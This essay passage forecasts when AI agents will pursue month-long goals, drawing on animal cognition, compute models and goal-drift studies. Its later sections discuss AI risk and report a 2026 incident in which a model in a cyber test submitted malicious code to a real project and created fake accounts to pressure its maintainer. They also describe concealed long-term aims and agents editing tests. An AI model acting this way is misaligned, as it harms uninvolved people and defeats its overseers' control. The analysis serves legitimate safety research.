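| 3 hours: OpenAI's delegated tasks, 50% success | 5.8 | About August 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 16 minutes: OpenAI's delegated tasks, 80% success | 9.3 | About September 2029 | Spring 2032 |

These dates depend on the starting figure being correct, the doubling time staying constant, and METR's rates applying to OpenAI's tasks, which nobody has shown. Naam's figures suggest that the dates in the last row may be too early, since the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has been growing slowly. Even the first row could be wrong by a lot if tasks longer than a week are unusually easy or hard for AI relative to the time they take people, as Nguyen and Fithian warn they might be.

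The pace could also change. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the August 2028 date moves to about April of that year. A slowdown would matter more for the later dates. In another talk for AI Engineer, Becker considered what would happen if the growth of computing power slowed around 2028. If its growth rate halved at the start of that year and AI progress slowed in proportion, each seven-month doubling would take 14 months, and the spring 2030 date would move to mid-2032.

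The starting point affects the date more than the rate. Starting from OpenAI's tasks instead of METR's adds 13 months at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one, while using the slower rate adds 7 months for METR's tasks and 20 for OpenAI's. A forecast of when AI will be able to pursue a goal for a month therefore depends heavily on whether the goal has clear tests of progress, as METR's tasks do, or needs the context and judgement that OpenAI's researchers still supply.

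## What carries over from animals to AI, and what misleads

Measurements of AI systems only cover tasks that take people up to about a week, so forecasts about month-long goals also need other evidence. Animals are one source, but people have drawn opposite forecasts from the same facts about them, depending on assumptions they seldom state.

### Opposite forecasts from the same facts

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason to expect a long delay. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to computers that could already reason. Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the programs reasoned about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed this gap to how long each ability had been evolving. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on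 seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it felt hard only because people are not yet good at it.

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* extends this argument to pursuing goals over long periods. A mouse that raids a pantry day after day is far more autonomous than any robot, and even simple animals behave purposefully. On this view, animals owe this ability to a vast amount of natural selection, so engineers will find it very hard to reproduce.

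A skill's age alone can't support that forecast. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that a skill is hard to reproduce only if it is old and improving at it greatly raised an animal's chances of leaving offspring. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but flexible pursuit of a distant goal may not. Selection strongly favoured nutcrackers that had food in March, but if internal clocks and cues were mostly enough to secure that food, selection may have done little to produce a general ability to pursue goals.

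Vision also shows that the evolutionary age of an ability is a poor guide to when AI will gain it. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that computers became much better at recognising objects around 2012, using ideas that mostly went back to the 1980s. The essay adds that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, but ignore the many that are easy for both, like noughts and crosses, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. Without a fair sample of tasks, we can't use the paradox to work out how hard month-long goals will be for AI.

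Someone who looks at brain size instead of age can reach the opposite forecast. A chickadee has a tiny brain but survives the winter on food it stored, so the ability seems to need little computation and might arrive early in AI. Moravec based his own dates on a similar comparison, between the power of computers and the number of operations a brain performs. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040.

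But a small brain shows only that an ability takes little computation to run. Developing that ability, through learning or evolution, may still take a great deal. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. If training is about as efficient as a child's learning, it would take around 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If it has to repeat the work of evolution, it would take around 10⁴¹, or a hundred trillion times as many. We can't tell from the size of a chickadee's brain which figure is closer.

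Evolution's solution may at least be compact, though a compact solution can still be hard to discover. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while Erdil estimates that the connections in a brain hold about 100 terabytes. The genome therefore can't specify those connections, and must mostly determine how the brain is built and how it learns. Cotra took this as a possible hint that there is relatively little to learn over periods of years.

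The forecast from small brains also assumes that the chickadee has the ability AI needs for long-horizon agency. If shortening days prompt most of its food storing, the chickadee is a bit like a thermostat, which keeps a house warm all winter without pursuing a goal in the relevant sense.

One reply to Ngo suggested a different reading, which gives animals much less weight because modern month-long projects are too recent for evolution to have adapted us to them. Moravec himself wrote that human minds evolved for the skills and memories of a stone-age life. People have coped with the complexity of the last ten thousand years through schooling, division of labour and written records.

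Erdil goes further and treats a skill's recency as a reason to expect AI to acquire it early. Managing large organisations is a new skill, people are bad at it, and the best managers are far better than typical ones. He takes this as evidence that evolution has barely optimised humans for the skill, so AI should take over substantial parts of management before it can replace plumbers. Ngo drew the opposite conclusion from the same human weakness because he assumed there had been strong selection for this ability.

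The predictions also depend on how we classify the ability. Erdil's argument implies that running a month-long project will come early if it counts as management, while Moravec's implies that it will come late if it counts as agency. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast in which Erdil took part, lists agency among the practical skills that remain difficult for AI despite its progress in reasoning. A real project involves both management and agency, so neither argument establishes when AI will be able to run one.

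The argument from recency seems to me the most defensible reason to discount the animal evidence, but it doesn't seem to justify optimism. Predicting share prices is a recent skill too, and AI may never be good at it. Erdil also concedes that there may be too little data to train AI for management.

### The cost of training on long tasks

Animals entered forecasting more directly through Cotra's 2020 model. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then asked when anyone could afford that much. Slightly simplified, the formula is

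training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, counted at human speed. H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to judge whether one version of the model is better than another. N is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires, and it grows with model size.

Cotra's example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 10¹¹ operations per second and an hour of play for each attempt. Under her scaling rule, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would need about 65 billion attempts. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at the price she used. If each attempt took a minute, the cost would fall to about $3 million. If each took a month, it would rise to about $144 billion.

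A month is about 2.6 million seconds, so training a model that is judged once a month takes about 2.6 million times as much compute as training one that is judged every second, if nothing else changes. Cotra called this interval, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and considered three ranges for it.

| Option | Range of H | Median H | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ operations |
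| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ operations |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ operations |

Cotra based her case for the long option on animals. A transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and standard training is far less efficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra therefore expected developers would have to train a model to learn efficiently, as evolution seems to have done with animals. Dogs, for instance, can spend months learning to guide blind people. Evolution selected ways of learning by how many offspring an animal left, and each generation took months or years, so Cotra used generation time as a naive starting point for H.

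The argument is weakest where it infers how developers must judge learners from how evolution judged them. Evolution had no teacher to approve of how a young animal was learning. Cotra saw this problem and listed several ways to shorten H. People can reward behaviour that usually works out well later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can also train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones, as the rules for adding small numbers work for large ones.

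OpenAI's system for the video game Dota became very strong with an H of only about 2 minutes, although a game usually lasts about 20. Training on short stretches was enough for it to win and to excel at fast combat, but left it mediocre at strategy for the whole game.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2023 that developers could train mostly on short tasks and then add a little training on longer ones. He estimated that transformative AI would take around 10²⁹ operations and thought people with Cotra's view had something like 10³⁶ in mind.

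Even a small share of long training examples can greatly raise the average length. If 99% of examples last a minute and 1% last a month, the average is more than seven hours. Cotra illustrated this with a model in which 80% of examples last a second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on, with each step ten times longer, up to about 32 years. The average is then 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years. Kokotajlo's reply therefore works only if month-long examples are very rare, or if developers can judge them long before the month is over.

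Results since 2025 mostly favour Kokotajlo. *h1* (2025) describes training language models on increasingly long chains of short maths questions. The models improved on long chains and on harder competition problems that were not built as chains. His reply needs this kind of carry-over, but each question has a definite answer, and solving a chain of them is very different from a month of work.

Developers are also training agents directly on long tasks. *KLong* (2026) aims to train agents on tasks that involve long-running experiments and produce more text than the model can take in at once. This suggests that some researchers don't expect training on short tasks to be enough, but it doesn't show how much training on long tasks an agent needs.

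The strongest evidence is that AI systems can already do week-long software tasks. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited better quality, long-term coherence and tenacity.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts GPT-3's training at about 10²³ operations and reports that effective computation has grown about 10.7 times a year. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Six years at that rate gives roughly 10²⁹, only a hundredth of the median for the short option in Cotra's table. This doesn't refute her estimates, because these systems are not transformative in her sense. But week-long software tasks probably didn't require training in which each attempt took weeks to judge.

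Software may be an unusually favourable case, because its results are quick to check. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that AI can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which are good. For work like that, developers might have to wait for slow results or rely on people's guesses about what will turn out well. OpenAI's research tasks, where the 50% horizon is about three hours, may be closer to this kind of work.

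Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of H mattered little to Cotra's forecast, which had a median of about 2050. It says the highest and lowest options roughly cancelled out, and her main error was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. This is compatible with H largely determining how much computation training needs, because the amount available also grows exponentially. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth Cotra expected, a 2.6-million-fold increase in the computation needed adds about 11.5 years, and at 10.7-fold growth it adds about six. Either delay is still large for anyone planning for the next decade.

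The same essay rules out the short option partly because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds, and this hasn't produced AGI. I think this confuses H, the length of an attempt in training, with the length of the tasks that the trained system can do. Kokotajlo predicted a system that trains mostly on short attempts and then manages week-long tasks.

### Differences that bias a forecast

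#### Text full of human plans

Unlike animals, language models learn from written project plans, diaries, manuals and accounts of what went wrong. They can pick up the usual order of steps in building a house or running a trial without first trying thousands of bad orders. Forecasts based on animals will therefore tend to date AI's ability to form long plans too late.

The bias is weaker for carrying plans out. People publish the finished program more often than a record of every decision made during the month it took to write. Epoch AI lists the availability of data for agentic tasks among the factors that will affect progress. Training may therefore teach language models what a good plan looks like but give them few examples of someone sticking to one.

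Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that learning from text is the wrong foundation. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people, whereas animals act and learn from what happens. If we understood a squirrel, he said, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied that language models could be a starting point for learning from experience. The progress of coding agents supports Patel, since reinforcement learning on top of a language model has produced systems that work for days. Sutton could still be right that these systems lack a squirrel's ability to keep learning throughout its life.

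#### Notes and copies

A nutcracker has to remember thousands of hiding places, but an AI agent can write down where it left things in a file and open it a month later. Its developers can also run many copies at once and use what they learn from one to improve all of them. Animals can't share improvements this way. As *The Resource Frame* puts it, birds developed wings "that bats will never share". If we judge how hard it is to pursue a goal for months by how hard it is for an animal to remember things that long, we will expect AI to do it later than it does.

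Notes help less when the plan is wrong. An agent that records a false conclusion may keep building on it, and some models make more mistakes when the record already contains mistakes. Copies of an agent also share its weaknesses. When METR ran an agent repeatedly on the same task, the runs usually all succeeded or all failed, so running an agent a hundred times may produce similar failures each time.

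#### No hunger and no lifelong body

Hunger can send a nutcracker back to its seeds even if it has forgotten why it stored them, so some of an animal's persistence comes from its body. An AI agent has no such drive. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes a language model as starting up from fixed weights, processing text and then dying. A forecaster who overlooks this difference will predict too early a date for AI that persists without prompting.

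The bias is reversed when an animal fails because of hunger. The capuchins that chose to wait for more food and then gave in were struggling against an appetite that an AI agent doesn't have, so their impatience is weak evidence about whether an agent could wait.

Engineers can also imitate a drive fairly easily. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) imagined a robot that mistook a stairwell for a room while looking for a cup. A separate program that always watched for drops took control and backed the robot away. An onlooker might say the robot became so frightened that it forgot the cup. A timer that starts an agent every morning and shows it its goal is even simpler. So the lack of a body probably delays the long-term pursuit of goals less than it first seems to, at least for goals that someone can write down.

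#### Survival and task scores

An animal has to find food, avoid predators and find a mate, and failing badly at any of these can leave it without descendants. Karpathy argues that this pushes animals towards general competence, while language models become very good at some tasks and stay poor at others because a failure doesn't kill them. An agent that can work on software for a week may therefore be much less reliable outside software than an animal that survives a week in the wild. If we treat success in one domain as a sign of animal-like robustness, we will expect general long-horizon agency too early.

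Developers can also reward AI systems directly for completing long tasks, which evolution couldn't do with animals. Being able to plan a two-year project wouldn't have helped a squirrel leave more offspring, so squirrels' inability to do it doesn't show that the ability is hard to produce. In this respect, evidence from animals makes the ability look further off than it is.

The difference affects what an agent wants as well as what it can do. *The Resource Frame* argues that animals have a basic drive to survive because evolution removed those without one, and that ordinary AI training doesn't select for survival in this way. It compares AI systems to dogs and dairy cattle, which people bred for usefulness. If that is right, we can't assume that an AI able to work for months will also try to preserve itself, and an analogy with wild animals would lead us to expect such behaviour too early.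 The essay acknowledges that models can learn survival-oriented goals from human text and that reinforcement learning could also produce them. Its argument is therefore a reason to doubt the analogy with wild animals, but doesn't show that these goals will be rare.

#### Species that are not independent cases

Ravens, jays, nutcrackers and New Caledonian crows all belong to the crow family. If they inherited an ability from one ancestor, finding it in all four is evidence that it evolved once. Bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans are also close relatives. The seven species that save tools or store food flexibly may therefore represent only two origins of foresight. Counting them as seven separate origins makes foresight look easier to evolve than it is, and so makes forecasts of long-horizon AI agency too early.

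Biologists deal with this by placing the species on a family tree and counting how many times a trait seems to have appeared. Moravec notes that octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from vertebrates, and that the last common ancestor of birds and mammals was probably not very bright. Similar abilities in distant relatives such as crows, apes and cuttlefish would therefore be better evidence than similar abilities in seven kinds of crow. The evidence for foresight is disputed in crows and apes, and the cuttlefish study tested waiting, so there are few clear independent cases.

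AI models are related to one another, as animal species are. Companies build new models from earlier ones, train them on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. If ten such models pass a planning test, they might all pass because of one feature of their shared training. A researcher who wants to know what produces the ability would learn more by comparing two models that differ in one respect, such as whether they were trained on long tasks.

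### Planning as something people copy

Many of these comparisons assume that individuals either evolve the ability to plan or work it out from experience. In a January 2023 essay, Schmied proposes that human planning is mostly a collection of separate habits that people pick up from one another. Schmied disclaims expertise in the relevant fields and relies largely on introspection for evidence.

Steven Byrnes had described ordering a cake that will arrive in a week as an example of the brain using its model of the world to plan. Schmied doubts this, partly because the reward comes so long after the order that the brain would struggle to learn the connection. Schmied thinks the person has learned from others that food arrives if you order it. Schmied likes cake too but had never thought of ordering it a week ahead. Likewise, a teenager may compare universities because people do that at the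 end of school, not because the teenager has calculated anything about the next forty years.

Schmied uses cultural selection to explain why copied habits look so much like planning. People whose habits happened to serve long-term goals were more successful, gained status and attracted imitators. Schmied guesses that an animal as intelligent as a person but with less inborn interest in others' approval would get very good at meeting its immediate needs and never develop general planning.

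If this is right, animal experiments are little help in predicting when AI will plan over months. Animals would lack the culture that human planning comes from, but language models train on a huge written record of it. The models could acquire long-range planning early, without an evolutionary history like a crow's. They would also acquire it unevenly. A model might do well at founding a software company, which thousands of people have written about, and badly at a long project of a kind nobody has described.

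Some evidence supports a weaker version of the idea. In his conversation with Sutton, Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Imitation explains how people learn a complicated plan, but not how they keep track of it or change it when the ice breaks up.

The strong version faces two problems. The Sokoban network learned to form and revise plans from reward alone, with nobody to imitate, so planning doesn't have to be learned from others, at least in a small puzzle. Shallice and Burgess's patients had grown up among people who run errands but still couldn't organise their own, so knowing the habits was not enough. Schmied could answer that their injuries had damaged whatever triggers the right habit at the right time, but persistence depends in large part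 on that ability.

Developers could test the idea by training two similar models, one of them on text with most descriptions of people planning removed. They could then give both the same training on tasks and compare them on short problems and long projects. If Schmied is right, the model trained on the filtered text should do much worse than the other on long projects but about as well on short problems.

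### Errors in testing animals and machines

A forecast can also be wrong because the tests behind it mismeasure what an animal or AI system can do. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that AI researchers are repeating mistakes that animal psychologists have spent a century learning to avoid.

Researchers can easily mistake a failed test for a missing ability, as happened with the gibbons that had to pick up sticks. Dogs did badly on a test of tracking hidden objects, in which an experimenter carried a treat behind a screen in a container and then showed them the empty container. Later work found that the dogs were paying attention to the container, and on other measures dogs do seem to understand that hidden objects still exist. Language models have had similar trouble adding large numbers. They read text in chunks, which can split a long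 number in awkward places, and they do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

The same mistake could make long-horizon agency look further away than it is. An agent that abandons a project on the third day may have lost track of the goal, or its scaffold may only have run out of room for notes.

Success on a test can also mislead. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s, was picking up unconscious cues from his owner. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to image-recognition systems that score as well as people on ordinary photographs but fail when the photographs are changed in ways people can't see. They recommend looking for other explanations of a success and designing tests that rule them out, while allowing for how the system perceives and acts.

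In a long project, the list of unfinished work may play the same role as the owner's cues, so it would be worth removing that list in projects like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent that needs the list can still be very useful.

A further error, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", is to judge animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. For example, someone who says an agent doesn't really pursue a goal because it needs reminders is applying a standard that most office workers would also fail, since they rely on calendars, colleagues and deadlines. This error makes both animals and AI seem further from human ability than they are.

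It can also affect measurements. METR times its tasks using only people's successful attempts, so a 50% success rate for AI does not mean that AI succeeds half as often as a typical expert would.

A fairer comparison would put people under the same constraints as an agent. For example, a month-long software project could go to a different programmer every morning, who would have only the code and the previous programmer's notes. If these programmers also drifted away from the goal, an agent's similar failure would be better evidence of the limits of working from notes than of a lack of persistence in AI.

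## When long pursuit of a goal becomes dangerous

A forecast of when AI systems will manage month-long work can be used to predict danger only if working that long makes a system more likely to do harm. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known reason to think it does.

### Steering round obstacles

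Soares was answering people who were reassured that language models didn't seem to want anything. In 2023 those models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares thought the two facts were more or less the same.

1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wandered off to a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach the one it started with.
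3. So a system that reliably finishes such tasks must keep finding ways round obstacles and returning to some target.
4. If a system brings about one outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, it wants that outcome "in the behaviorist sense".

The last step is a definition and implies nothing about feelings. Soares gives the example of a blender. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

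These four steps are nearly true by definition, as Soares admits. The argument for danger depends on two further claims. The first is that the system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution, for example, gave people desires for food, warmth and friends, which used to lead to more offspring, but people with those desires then invented contraception. The second claim is that anyone who tries to shut the system down is another obstacle to its target.

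Research on animals suggests that duration matters much less to this argument than flexibility. When Perdeck moved migrating starlings to Switzerland, only the adults corrected their course, so only they come close to wanting to reach their winter range in Soares's sense. An animal that fattens for winter on an internal clock achieves a result months away with very little steering.

Flexible pursuit of a goal can also be brief. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, and the game may be over in minutes. Soares's argument therefore implies that wanting increases with the range of obstacles a system can overcome. Time horizon is a rough guide to that range, because a month-long software project usually contains more obstacles than an hour-long one. But an agent could watch a training run for a month and meet hardly any obstacles.

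Steven Byrnes, who had objected to Ngo's scale, reviewed Soares's post critically but agreed with its main point. As he described it, investors complain that AI doesn't work hard towards distant goals by itself, while people worried about safety are relieved that it doesn't, so progress for investors is bad news for safety. But he listed three reasons why disaster need not follow.

- A system can want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, and the second can win when they conflict. An employee who badly wants a promotion may still refuse to lie to get it.
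- Developers might build the want so that it doesn't make betraying people look attractive in new situations. Byrnes thinks this is sound in principle but doubts that it is practical.
- People could decide not to build systems that pursue distant goals by themselves, despite the commercial pressure.

The employee is the most useful of these cases for a forecast. She may be as persistent as a colleague who would lie, so we couldn't tell which one to worry about by measuring how long each can work towards a promotion.

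### Capable systems without goals of their own

In *The Resource Frame*, Eric Drexler argues that highly capable AI doesn't have to consist of agents with their own goals. Many arguments that AI is dangerous start from the observation that staying in operation and gathering resources would help with almost any final goal. Drexler accepts this but points out that it applies only to systems that act on a final goal, and that a system can reason about goals when asked without pursuing any.

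He proposes to run large projects the way organisations already do. Some models would draft alternative plans and others would evaluate them. People would choose a plan, other models would carry out parts of it with limited authority and resources, and still others would check the results. A project could then last for years without any one model pursuing its outcome for long.

Soares could reply that Drexler's arrangement as a whole still steers round obstacles towards a target, and so wants something in Soares's sense. That seems right, but it matters who can change the target. The people who choose between plans can also drop the project, and no single model can treat them as an obstacle.

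Drexler argues that a single counterexample would refute his opponents, because they must claim that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the danger is unavoidable, but it is less helpful to a forecaster, who has to predict which designs companies will use. Companies are training single agents on longer and longer tasks, and Drexler accepts that some designs and training methods can produce agents that pursue goals. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect danger to depend on design, but if developers choose the riskier designs, it gives no reason to expect danger later than Soares does.

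### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Both sides assume that we could find out whether a system has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that we cannot measure this objectively.

Under one earlier proposal, a mouse in a maze is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the result depends on how the observer describes the goal. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat now or claim the food for later. All of these descriptions could predict the same path through the maze.

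An AI agent raises the same problem. If it works on a program until every test passes, its goal may be a working program, passing tests or the user's approval. These goals lead to different behavior only in unusual situations, such as when the agent finds that it can edit the tests.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

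This experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. It compared the weights of separately trained networks, which can differ greatly even when the networks do the same thing. Bush and colleagues worked inside a single Sokoban network and could both read and redirect its plan. A goal may therefore be measurable in one system even if no general formula identifies goals in every system.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept some measurement, and recommend observing how agents behave in realistic simulations, including how persistent they are and whether they respect norms. That may be enough for safety, because a tester can learn that an agent will break a rule to get past an obstacle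 without knowing exactly what the agent's goal is.

### Whether smarter systems are less coherent

An AI with a bad goal might not pursue it for long if intelligent systems tend to undermine themselves. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People, for example, are cleverer than other animals but constantly undermine their own goals. Sohl-Dickstein expected AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

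He tested the idea with a survey. Four people each listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans or organisations, for 60 entries in all. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence in three ways, including how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed goal.

Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the raters judged the more intelligent entries to be less coherent. They mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and warned that the raters were few and had similar backgrounds.

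When the raters judged how coherent living things are, they may have been ranking simplicity, which is almost the opposite of what matters for Soares's argument. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The oak won't pull the lever when it is dry, but it still seems coherent because a simple description covers everything it does. A rat does many more things and is harder to sum up, yet unlike the oak, it can pass the devaluation test for goal-directed behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein had seen part of this problem, noting that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but harder for us to understand.

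The writer Gwern Branwen made a more basic objection, that being more coherent doesn't protect a weaker creature. People are much less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standard, yet they kill huge numbers of them by cleaning the sink. The danger depends on how much a system can do despite its incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein himself made the similar point that if a system's raw ability increases tenfold while the share it applies coherently halves, it is still five times as effective.

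In 2026 he and others replaced the raters with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose we ask two agents to keep a room at 20 degrees. One always settles on 23, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance and incoherence are both 0. The other settles on 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1.

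Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and sometimes less.

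Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a writer who posts as RobertM pointed out that a model can score as highly incoherent while making almost no errors. If an agent is meant to keep a room at 20 degrees and keeps it at an average of 20.01, with a variance of 0.04, its incoherence is more than 99%, though few people would call its behavior incoherent. RobertM also objected that the small networks in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, rather than because they could do what people wanted but did something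 else.

The finding about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, long arguments can make more answers look plausible than short ones can. If so, answers reached by long arguments would vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

The researchers agreed, in a reply to RobertM, that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had misled people. They had measured whether errors agree across separate attempts at a task, not whether the errors within one attempt are consistent with each other. A month-long plan depends on consistency within an attempt, since an agent could choose a different bad plan each time and still carry each one out carefully.

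### Keeping and losing an assigned goal

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, come closer to testing consistency within one attempt. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents an explicit goal in a simulated trading environment and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. All the models drifted to some extent. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). A busy agent can get through that much text, roughly a novel's worth, in hours, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would keep to its goal over a month.

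Drift tended to increase as models became more likely to continue patterns in the growing record of their past actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same simulation and found that newer models mostly resisted pressure. But they often drifted when the experimenters started them with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

This matters for long projects because agents often take over from one another using notes and logs. If one agent departs slightly from the plan and its successors treat the departure as part of the plan, a harmful goal could arise that no model started with. Drift can also disrupt a harmful goal, since an agent that loses track of what its users want may lose track of an unwanted aim just as easily. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce drift, but it is unclear whether training an agent to keep to assigned goals would also make unassigned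 ones more stable.

### Three routes to harm

How much persistence an AI system needs before it can do harm depends on how the harm comes about.

**Overreach within one task.** An agent breaks a limit to finish what someone asked it to do. It needs no goal of its own, and it needs to persist only until the task is over, which could be a few minutes. Soares's argument applies directly here, since the agent treats the limit as an obstacle.

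**A goal carried across sessions.** An agent pursues an outcome that nobody assigned, stops, and resumes in later sessions. Something has to preserve the goal between sessions. It could be a file of notes, which people can find and delete, or a tendency that training has built into the model, which every new copy starts with. The pursuit might last for months even though each session is short, so an agent with a time horizon of a few hours could do this, much as a squirrel fills a winter store one nut at a time.

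A system with **a concealed long-term aim** behaves well now because it expects to achieve something else later. This requires the most foresight, because the system has to represent a future situation and act differently today because of it. But it doesn't require long periods of work. The system could wait a year and then do the harm in minutes, so its time horizon is weak evidence of whether it could wait like this.

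Each route has innocent explanations that resemble those in the animal experiments.

| Route | Evidence that would show it | Rival explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach within one task | The agent breaks a limit it can state correctly, and stops once someone completes or cancels the task | The instructions were ambiguous about what it was allowed to do |
| Goal carried across sessions | Separate sessions work towards the same unassigned outcome, even when the users and prompts differ | Something in each session prompted the same act afresh |
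| Concealed long-term aim | Different kinds of behaviour in many settings all serve one undisclosed outcome, and altering the model's internal signal for that outcome changes them | A cue triggers the bad behaviour, with no representation of a later outcome |

The last rival explanation is the hardest to rule out, as it was for birds that store food when the days shorten. A model that behaves worse in one setting than in another may have simply learned a different habit for each, without waiting for anything. Such a habit could still be very dangerous, but developers would look for it and correct it differently.

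### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that AI agents had acted against real people during its tests of hacking ability. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

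AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that this run lasted more than 30 hours. The model may have spent some of that time waiting, since the attack depended on another person's response.

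The model failed to find a way into the simulated network, then mistook two unrelated developers for part of the exercise because of coincidences in names. Chaos Labs adds that in several runs a configuration error had wrongly marked the intended way in as off limits. The testers had therefore partly created the obstacle, which makes the case a fairly good example of what Soares described, where an agent blocked on one path finds another to the same target.

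The model's behaviour would be less worrying if it had honestly mistaken real people for simulated ones, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

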